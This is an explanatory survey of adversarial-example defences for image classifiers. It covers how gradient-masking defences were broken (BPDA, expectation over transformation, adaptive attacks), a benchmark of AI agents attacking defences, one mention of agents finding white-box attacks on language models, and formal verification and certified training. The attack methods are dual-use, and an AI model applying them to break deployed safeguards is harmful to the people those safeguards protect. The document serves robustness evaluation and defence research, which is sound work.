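Athalye and colleagues examined the nine uncertified defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness. They found that seven relied on gradient masking that follows from a defence's design, which they call obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, staying within the threat model set out in each defence's paper.

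Obfuscated gradients took three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as in the rounding example. BPDA deals with these.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence makes random choices. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs an optimisation loop on each image. The attacker can rewrite the problem to avoid differentiating through the loop, or use BPDA.

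Thermometer encoding, for example, shattered the gradient by turning each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. BPDA cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding. The encoding had made the network less robust, because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

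Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers' best attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack using EOT, and accuracy fell to zero. PixelDefend used a generative model to clean up each image before classification, and its developers considered the combined system too hard to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient with BPDA, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

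### Warning signs

An evaluator can often detect gradient masking without knowing its cause. Giving an attacker more steps, more knowledge or more room should never make the attack less successful. If it does, the search is failing. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one, although the iterative attack could have taken the same single step.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more.
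- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- Success does not rise as the permitted change grows.
- Success does not reach 100% when the permitted change is unlimited.

The paper on thermometer encoding showed one of these symptoms. Adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

The error-correcting defence's developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey at that radius, so no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. The developers nevertheless presented the falling accuracy curve as "crucial evidence" that they were not masking gradients.

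No single test catches every case. In the rounding example, the single-step attack and PGD both fail completely, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem, but a gradient-free attack or a test at a very large radius would. Athalye and colleagues caution that the symptoms they list may not cover every case of gradient masking.

### Thirteen defences that had tried harder

The advice had an effect. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these better-tested defences were robust, they chose thirteen based on varied ideas from three leading machine learning conferences, and showed that all thirteen were less robust than claimed. The table gives six of the results, all on CIFAR-10. The radius is 8/255 except for Ensemble Diversity, where it is 0.01.

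| Defence | Idea | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Each layer keeps only its largest values | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Each of many networks learns a different two-way split of the classes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Several networks learn to disagree about the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
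| Mixup Inference | The model averages its answers over blends with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | The system drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, generative version | Each class has its own adversarially trained detector | 55% | 37% |

Some of the original attacks had not run for long enough. The Ensemble Diversity paper tested its defence with ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, then lowered it to 10% with 250 steps and to 7% with three repetitions. They then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary back towards it. A few runs of this attack removed the remaining accuracy.

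In other papers, the attack maximised the wrong quantity. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training uses a detector for each class, and the system picks the class with the highest score. The developers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, raising both by 4 increases the quantity the attack maximises from 3 to 7, but the system still picks the correct class. An attack that maximises this quantity can therefore fail even with a perfect optimiser. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to resist their attacks because its developers seemed to have done everything right. Their attack took each wrong class in turn and raised its score above all the others.

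Randomness caused further mistakes. The original evaluation of Mixup Inference attacked several random versions of the model separately and averaged the resulting images, but averaging the images from failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the random blending in every gradient computation. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the underlying network achieves without blending, so nearly all the apparent benefit disappeared.

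Breaking the thirteen defences required no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all of them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning to each defence.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, was disappointed that the defences had failed in much the same ways as those of 2018. Only three of the thirteen papers lacked an adaptive attack, and the papers argued at length that their defences did not merely obstruct the optimiser. He gave three reasons why such papers get through review. Good evaluations are difficult. Each big conference received 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the few reviewers with experience of attacking defences. Researchers also have little incentive to break their own work, because a successful attack turns six months of building a defence into a negative result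 that they cannot publish.

These figures are not a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the defences at random and Carlini co-authored all three re-evaluations. However, adversarial examples are easy to check, and the developers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked. The developers of the thirteenth did not reply. Some of the ideas also had a little merit. Tramèr and colleagues could not get the classifier inside ME-Net below 10% accuracy, although it was trained without adversarial examples.

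### Checklists, indicators and planted examples

Researchers have tried several ways to catch bad evaluations before publication. One is a checklist of common flaws, which Carlini and colleagues included in their 2019 guidelines. They describe its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could satisfy all of them and some of the strongest known defences, including that of Mądry and colleagues, fail at least one.

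A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows how researchers fill in such a checklist. It answers the item on threat models partly by stating that the defence does not use masked gradients, which an evaluation ought to establish. Under adaptive attacks, it lists three methods, but two are standard attacks and only one was designed for the model. Readers can check these answers, but the answers cannot show that the attacks were strong enough. Five of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke came out in 2020, a year after the checklist.

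*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) uses automatic measurements to detect failing attacks and suggest repairs. It divides failures into those caused by the loss surface, such as obfuscated gradients, and those caused by the attack's own optimisation. One indicator detects when an attack passes through an adversarial example but ends on an image that the model classifies correctly. Many programs return only the last image, so they lose the adversarial example. The paper found this fault in the PGD code of the four most-used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. It is easy to fix by making the program keep the best image it has found. But this kind of indicator cannot help when the search never finds an adversarial example.

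A planted test deals with that problem by guaranteeing that there is an adversarial example to find. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes changing the defended network's last layer so that one exists within the permitted radius, then running the evaluation's attack on the modified network. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure on the real defence is little evidence that the defence is robust. Laboratories use positive controls for the same reason, to confirm that a test can detect what it is meant to detect.

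This test could have exposed weak evaluations in eleven of thirteen peer-reviewed defences that other researchers later broke. This is the best result for any of the three remedies, though it comes from defences already known to be weak. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a strong evaluation, because an attack may find the planted example and still miss others that are harder to reach. The basic version also assumes that the network ends in a linear layer.

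### Diffusion purification

The problems returned with diffusion-based purification, a newer kind of defence. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. The defence adds noise to an incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. This is meant to remove the attacker's small changes along with the noise. PixelDefend had tried something similar with an older type of generative model. Purification is random and takes many steps, so it meets two of the three conditions Athalye and colleagues had warned about.

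*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested where these defences' robustness came from by telling a white-box attacker the random choices in advance. It concluded that the defences relied mainly on randomness to evade effective attack directions, and were poor at removing adversarial changes.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a synthesis of research on robustness testing, summarises how Kassis and colleagues re-evaluated purification in 2025. Earlier evaluations had computed the gradient through the diffusion process incorrectly. They had also purified each image only once, and because purification is random, an attack that usually works can fail on a single run. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both mistakes, robustness collapsed, even for versions that purify an image several times and take a majority vote.

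Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which look more like natural variation and are harder for a diffusion model to remove. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different an image may look instead of confining it to a norm ball, so these results are not directly comparable with those for a radius of 8/255.

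The same paper proposes a new purifier and reports that it remains substantially more robust under the low-frequency attack. The paper also tests the new purifier on adversarial examples made for an older one. This is weak evidence, because Tramèr and colleagues found that transferred attacks often fail even on vulnerable models. No one who wants to break the new purifier has yet designed an attack specifically for it.

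### Handing the job to AI agents

Breaking the thirteen defences of 2020 took four researchers two months. If AI agents could do such work, every new defence could face a determined attacker before publication. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure how close agents are to doing this. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could run the defences from only 46 of these papers, mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions, so many published claims of robustness are hard to retest.

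The benchmark contains 51 implementations from those papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a standard ℓ∞ radius. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on clean images. Breaking a defence by this standard is different from refuting a published claim, and some implementations are simplified, so a break does not settle whether the original defence works.

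In the conference version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences simplified as exercises but 37% of those in real research code. A few months earlier, the best single agent had broken about a fifth of the real ones. These agents ran on models released by mid-2025, so agents using current models would probably do better.

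The agents often got stuck where human evaluators had. In the earlier tests, the best agent on real code produced differentiable versions of 22 of the 51 defences and broke 11. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right repair. Old software was also an obstacle. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow library.

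Agents may have made more progress in attacking language models. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that discovered white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. However, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that expert humans routinely succeeded where automated attacks had failed.

### What held up

Evaluation practice improved in these years, both in the use of adaptive attacks and in the sharing of code. Code for seven of the ten detectors from 2017 was unavailable, even on request. By 2020, code for all thirteen defences was either public or shared on request. Tramèr and colleagues needed this access to trace failures to particular lines of a program.

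Adversarial training also survived. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for it, and they noted that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the tests for obfuscated gradients. The other defence to survive was a variant of adversarial training with a much more modest claim, about 16% accuracy at a radius of 0.015. Adversarial training probably held up because it changes only the network's weights. At test time the attacker faces an ordinary network, with no rounding, random choices or clean-up stage to obscure the gradient.

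Several of the broken defences were built on adversarial training, and some were less robust than adversarial training alone. ME-Net combined with adversarial training reaches 32% robust accuracy, while the same type of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone.

Adversarial training can still produce masking. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found it in TRADES, a well-established variant, under certain settings of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to robustness. An adversarially trained network therefore needs the same tests as any other defence.

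## How can a network be proved correct on every input near a given one?

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences, but even for it, only an upper bound on robustness is known. A proof has to cover every point in the norm ball, and there are far too many to check one by one, so verifiers use the network's weights to calculate its possible outputs over a whole region of inputs at once.

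A classifier's margin over a wrong class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. A CIFAR-10 classifier is robust at an image if all nine margins stay positive throughout the ball, so a verifier has to calculate how low each margin can go.

In a trained ReLU network, the ReLUs, which turn negative inputs into zero, are usually the only nonlinear part. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input, and finding its lowest value is easy. The difficulty is the number of sign combinations. Each network in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

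### Exact methods

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced an early exact verifier in *Reluplex*. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs (optimising a linear function under linear constraints). Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first allows them to take values that violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repeated corrections fail.

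Katz and colleagues used it to check ten safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition still uses these networks, but allows 116 seconds per property.

Another exact method translates the network into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let z be a ReLU's input and h its output, and suppose that z lies somewhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. The translation adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires

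h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, these constraints force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The four inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and a general-purpose solver can search over the values of a.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used this method to check one MNIST classifier on every test image at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved the classifier robust on the rest. The upper and lower bounds on its robustness were therefore equal, as they are for a linear classifier.

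Reluplex and mixed-integer programming are both complete, given enough time. How much time they may need is the subject of a theorem.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick because it takes only one run of the network. But finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard in the worst case as thousands of other problems with no known efficient algorithm.

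The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take a formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which have to be true at once. Deciding whether any choice of true and false values achieves this is a classic NP-complete problem, called 3-SAT. To turn the formula into a network, give each letter an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, let

s = x_A + x_B + (1 − x_C).

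When the inputs are all 0 or 1, s is the number of true parts in the clause, so ReLU(1 − s) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

The network must also rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so a second output can sum it over all the letters. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

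VNN-COMP uses networks built on this principle to test verifiers for bugs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the test set has 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them solvable, so the organisers know the right answers in advance.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. ReluSplitter, another source of test problems for the competition, rewrites a network into one that gives the same outputs but is harder to verify. It replaces ReLUs whose input always has the same sign with ones whose input can have either sign.

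### Interval and linear bounds

An incomplete verifier avoids the worst-case running time of exact verification by computing a lower bound on the minimum margin. If the bound is positive, it is a certificate of robustness. The verifier is sound, assuming exact arithmetic, but its bounds may be loose, so a network with a negative bound may still be robust.

A network with two inputs shows how this works. Let x₁ be between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around the point (1, 0.5). The network computes

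h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₂ − h₁,

and the claim is that y > 0.7 throughout the ball.

Interval arithmetic calculates a range for each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Here x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.3, 0.7] and x₁ + x₂ in [1.3, 1.7]. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The lowest h₂ minus the highest h₁ is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the highest h₂ minus the lowest h₁ is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. So y lies in [0.6, 1.4], which does not prove the claim.

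No input produces y = 0.6, because the lowest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.9 and the highest h₁ requires x₁ = 1.1. Interval arithmetic does not account for this conflict because it keeps only a range for each neuron and discards how the neurons depend on the same inputs.

Linear bounds keep the connection by writing each neuron as a linear function of the inputs. Since both ReLUs pass on their inputs unchanged,

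y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.

The range of x₂ then puts y in [0.8, 1.2], which proves the claim.

Interval arithmetic could also have proved it by cutting the ball into smaller pieces. If the range of x₁ is cut into four slices of width 0.05, the lower bound on each slice is 0.75. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, which have five. For a CIFAR-10 image, even halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

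### When a ReLU's sign is undecided

The next example moves the centre of the ball to (0.5, 0.5), and the claim is y > 0.75. Both inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6], so x₁ + x₂ is still always positive, but z = x₁ − x₂ now ranges over [−0.2, 0.2]. The first ReLU may be on or off, depending on the input, so the network is no longer a single linear function over the ball.

Verifiers can enclose such a ReLU between straight lines. On the interval from l to u, its graph is flat up to zero and then rises to the point (u, u). The straight line joining the ends of the graph lies above it everywhere, so

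h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this line encloses a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the graph. Letting a take any value from 0 to 1 in the exact mixed-integer description gives the same triangle.

In the example the upper line is h₁ ≤ 0.5z + 0.1. Substituting it gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1.

At x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, the right-hand side reaches its minimum of 0.7. This is better than the 0.6 that interval arithmetic gives, but still too low to prove the claim. The bound is loose because the enclosure allows h₁ to be 0.1 at this point, when it is really zero.

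CROWN, a widely used method, does this for deep networks by working backwards from the output. It writes the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer and replaces every ReLU there with a straight line above or below it, whichever keeps the bound valid. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the inputs alone. The lowest value of that linear function over the norm ball is then given by the same formula as for a linear classifier.

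Where the calculation needs a line below an undecided ReLU, h ≥ αz is valid for any α between 0 and 1. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to search for the α at each ReLU that gives the tightest bound. Attackers use the same kind of search, but if the search for α gets stuck, the bound is still valid, though looser than necessary.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the example into two cases settles it. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which is also at least 0.8. The two cases cover the whole ball, so the claim y > 0.75 is true.

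Branch and bound applies this idea systematically:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this case is proved.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample. If there is one, stop, because the claim is false.
3. If neither step settles the case, choose an undecided ReLU and split the case in two, one with its input positive and one with its input negative.
4. Treat each new case in the same way until none are left or time runs out.

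In the worst case, n undecided ReLUs lead to 2ⁿ cases, or about a million when n is 20. But fixing one ReLU narrows the possible ranges of others in later layers. And if a bound proves a case after three splits, the 2¹⁷ cases below it don't need to be checked. Tight bounds and a good choice of which ReLU to split therefore save a lot of time.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with the linear bounds described above and runs them on graphics processors (GPUs), which can handle many cases in parallel. The β refers to extra parameters that let the bound account for the splits already made. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also use a mixed-integer solver. NeuralSAT, a competing tool, uses a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When it finds that a combination of ReLU signs is impossible, it records the conflict so that it can skip other cases with the same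 combination.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Splitting takes a lot of computation, so researchers first tried to improve the bounds themselves. Many verifiers at the time enclosed each ReLU separately in a convex region, and differed mainly in the region they used and in how accurately they solved the resulting problem. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) brought these methods into one framework in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They found that no method in the framework can give a better bound than the exact solution of the linear program that uses the triangle for every ReLU, because the triangle is the smallest convex region around a single ReLU.

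They then solved that program for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between what faster verifiers could prove and what PGD could break. Most of the looseness therefore came from enclosing the ReLUs one at a time, and better solvers could not remove it.

The barrier appears in the example. The triangle's bound of 0.7 is the best available to any method that encloses h₁ using only its input z = x₁ − x₂. But since x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0.4, we also have h₁ ≤ x₁ − 0.4. This inequality uses x₁ directly, and it gives y ≥ x₂ + 0.4 ≥ 0.8, the true minimum, without any splitting.

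Current verifiers get past the barrier both by splitting ReLUs and by adding cutting planes, which are inequalities that relate several neurons to each other. The barrier limits only one family of bounds, so other verification methods can still succeed, though they generally take more computing time.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Whether verification succeeds also depends on how the network was trained. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture at a radius of 8/255. One had ordinary adversarial training and kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a branch-and-bound verifier given up to 600 seconds per image could not certify any of the first 500 test images. The other network, trained to be easy to verify, kept 36.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified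 35.8% of the same images.

The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two, because its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to about 42%.

Certified training computes the loss from the verifier's lower bounds on the margins, so the result is never below the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the attacked image, which never exceeds the worst case. Suppose y in the first example is the margin between two classes, so that the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ʸ). An attack that finds the true minimum, y = 0.8, gives a loss of 0.37, while the interval bound, y = 0.6, gives 0.44. Training that lowers the second loss also raises the margin that interval arithmetic can prove.

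The simplest method of this kind is interval bound propagation (IBP), which uses plain interval arithmetic. It needs only the centre and the radius of each range. For a layer with weights W and offset b, a centre c and radius r become

c′ = W·c + b, r′ = |W|·r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range. The ranges grow quickly from layer to layer, so training usually begins with a tiny ball and enlarges it gradually.

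Training with these loose bounds produces better networks than training with tighter ones. De Palma attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of interval bounds, which make the loss easier to minimise. Tighter bounds are still better for verifying the network after training.

Networks trained only on interval bounds are easy to verify but misclassify many ordinary images. Later methods therefore mix in adversarial training. SABR applies interval arithmetic to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole ball. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

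loss = α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked image).

With α = 0.5, the loss in the example would be about 0.40. A mixed loss like this may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss no longer guarantees that the network is robust. That guarantee comes from running a verifier on the finished network.

### The best certified accuracy so far

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned the main methods and compared them with earlier published results. The table gives the highest certified accuracy they list for each method on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The last row is for a network from a VNN-COMP benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe.

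| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP (interval bounds combined with CROWN) | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| MTL-IBP, VNN-COMP 2026 network | 57.19% | 35.49% |

Certified accuracy at this radius has barely changed since 2021, when a plain IBP network already reached 34.97%. Accuracy on clean images has improved, but it remains far below the 93.68% of the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at such large radii and notes that Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast their output can change, do better there.

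More computing time for verification would not help much either. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left only 1.34% of the test images undecided for the network in the last row, so that network's true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%.

Progress has been faster at the smaller radius of 2/255, where certified accuracy rose from 52.85% in 2021 to 66.04% for the corresponding VNN-COMP network. Verification is also a bigger obstacle at this radius. A wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but another 14.33% of the images remained undecided, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%.

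Some published figures overstate how well these training methods would do on new images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos point out that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set. When the three chose settings using separate images, the trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy were almost always worse. The certificate for a test image is still valid, however the settings were chosen.

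They also found that verifying the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 227 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. The comparison between methods came out the same under both limits. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising time limits to gain a few more certificates.

### The verification competition

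The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Participants propose benchmarks, and the regular track consists of those that at least half of the participants vote for. Each benchmark is a set of related problems, and each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and most benchmarks have a total time limit of about six hours.

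A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and none for an undecided problem, and it loses 150 points for each wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives every benchmark the same weight.

The 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600. It settled 2,575 problems, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082. NeuralSAT came second, settling 2,437 problems. According to the report, the best tools were converging on the same design, which combines linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and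 bound.

That design won again in July 2026, when the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a newcomer, settled 3,108 with no recorded wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A tool built largely by an AI system can therefore already compete with one that grew out of years of published research.

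The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, suggest how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the problems that CROWN could solve alone. Even so, a standard attack found most of the counterexamples, while most of the proofs needed more than a single pass of linear bounds.

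α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems in 2026, but this is not a success rate for neural networks in general. Participants choose the problems, usually with current tools in mind. Almost a third of them, 1,080 in all, also came from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters each.

### How large a network can be

The networks in the competition are small by current standards, as these examples from 2026 show. Ladner and colleagues list the number of parameters and the number of inputs that can vary.

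| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifying CIFAR-10 images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying ImageNet photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

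How hard a problem is depends on more than the number of parameters. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces. VGGNet16 has the most parameters of any network in the competition, but it is used in only 18 problems, and in some of these the attacker may change only one pixel.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. To keep verification manageable, the ViT benchmark uses transformers with only two or three layers and replaces one standard operation with a simpler one. Its radius is also only 1/255, an eighth of the usual size. These networks classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, several million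 times as many as these transformers.

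## Can a classifier be built so that its guarantee is cheap to compute?

Researchers can design a classifier so that its guarantee is easy to calculate, instead of verifying a finished network. One way is to limit how fast the network's output can change with its input. Another, called randomised smoothing, is to classify many noisy copies of the input and take the majority answer. Both now work on full-size ImageNet photographs, mostly for input changes measured by ℓ2 distance.

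### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function is K-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than K·r. Suppose a two-class classifier answers according to the sign of a score f(x). If f is K-Lipschitz, an attacker has to move the input by at least |f(x)|/K to bring the score to zero, so |f(x)|/K is a certified radius. For a linear classifier, K is the length of the weight vector, and this radius is the exact ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary.

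With more than two classes, the certificate depends on the gap between the top score and each of the others. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and its whole list of scores is 1-Lipschitz. An attacker closes the gap of 2 fastest by lowering the first score and raising the second equally, which shrinks the gap by at most √2 for each unit of distance. The certified radius is therefore 2/√2, or about 1.41. Computing it takes one run of the network and one division.

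A good K is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of all the layers in a deep network gives a valid K, but usually one that is far too large. For example, one layer might double the first of two inputs and halve the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer can double a distance, so the product is 4, but together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. In a network with ten such pairs, the product would be 4¹⁰, and the certified radius would be about a millionth of the one the true constant gives.

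The product is so loose because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they only rotate or reflect their inputs, which preserves every distance and gives each matrix a constant of exactly 1. A chain of them also preserves every distance, so the product of their constants is exact.

The nonlinear steps between the matrices matter too. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it erases all differences between negative values. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead takes the absolute value of three quarters of the values in each layer and leaves the rest unchanged. The slope is then always 1 or −1, so small changes pass through at full size.

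### How LipNeXt stays orthogonal

An ordinary training step adds a small correction to a matrix, which generally makes it no longer orthogonal. Earlier methods computed an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters at every step, which was slow. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation, so the result stays orthogonal. The exact formula for the rotation is an infinite series, and for small steps Hu and colleagues keep only its first three terms. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in two dimensions, the truncation changes lengths by about one part in ten million. Hu and colleagues remove the accumulated error once per pass through the training data by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

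Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels by convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Hu and colleagues state a theorem that, on a single channel whose opposite edges are joined, a convolution preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Without the shifts, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

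Their proof of the theorem has a gap, and the theorem fails for very small images. On a ring of three pixels, the convolution with weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserves every distance, though it is not a shift. For three-by-three convolutions, the theorem holds on images at least five pixels wide and high. The certificates are still valid, because they rely only on the easy half of the theorem, that shifts preserve distance.

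### What LipNeXt can certify

Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues trained networks with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. The larger one classified 41.0% of clean photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at ℓ2 radius 1. The corresponding figures were 40.2% and 21.1% for the smaller one, and 18.8% and 14.2% for the earlier network in their comparison, which had 51 million parameters. A change of ℓ2 length 1 can move one of a photograph's 150,528 colour values from 0 to 255, or 1,000 of them by 8 steps each.

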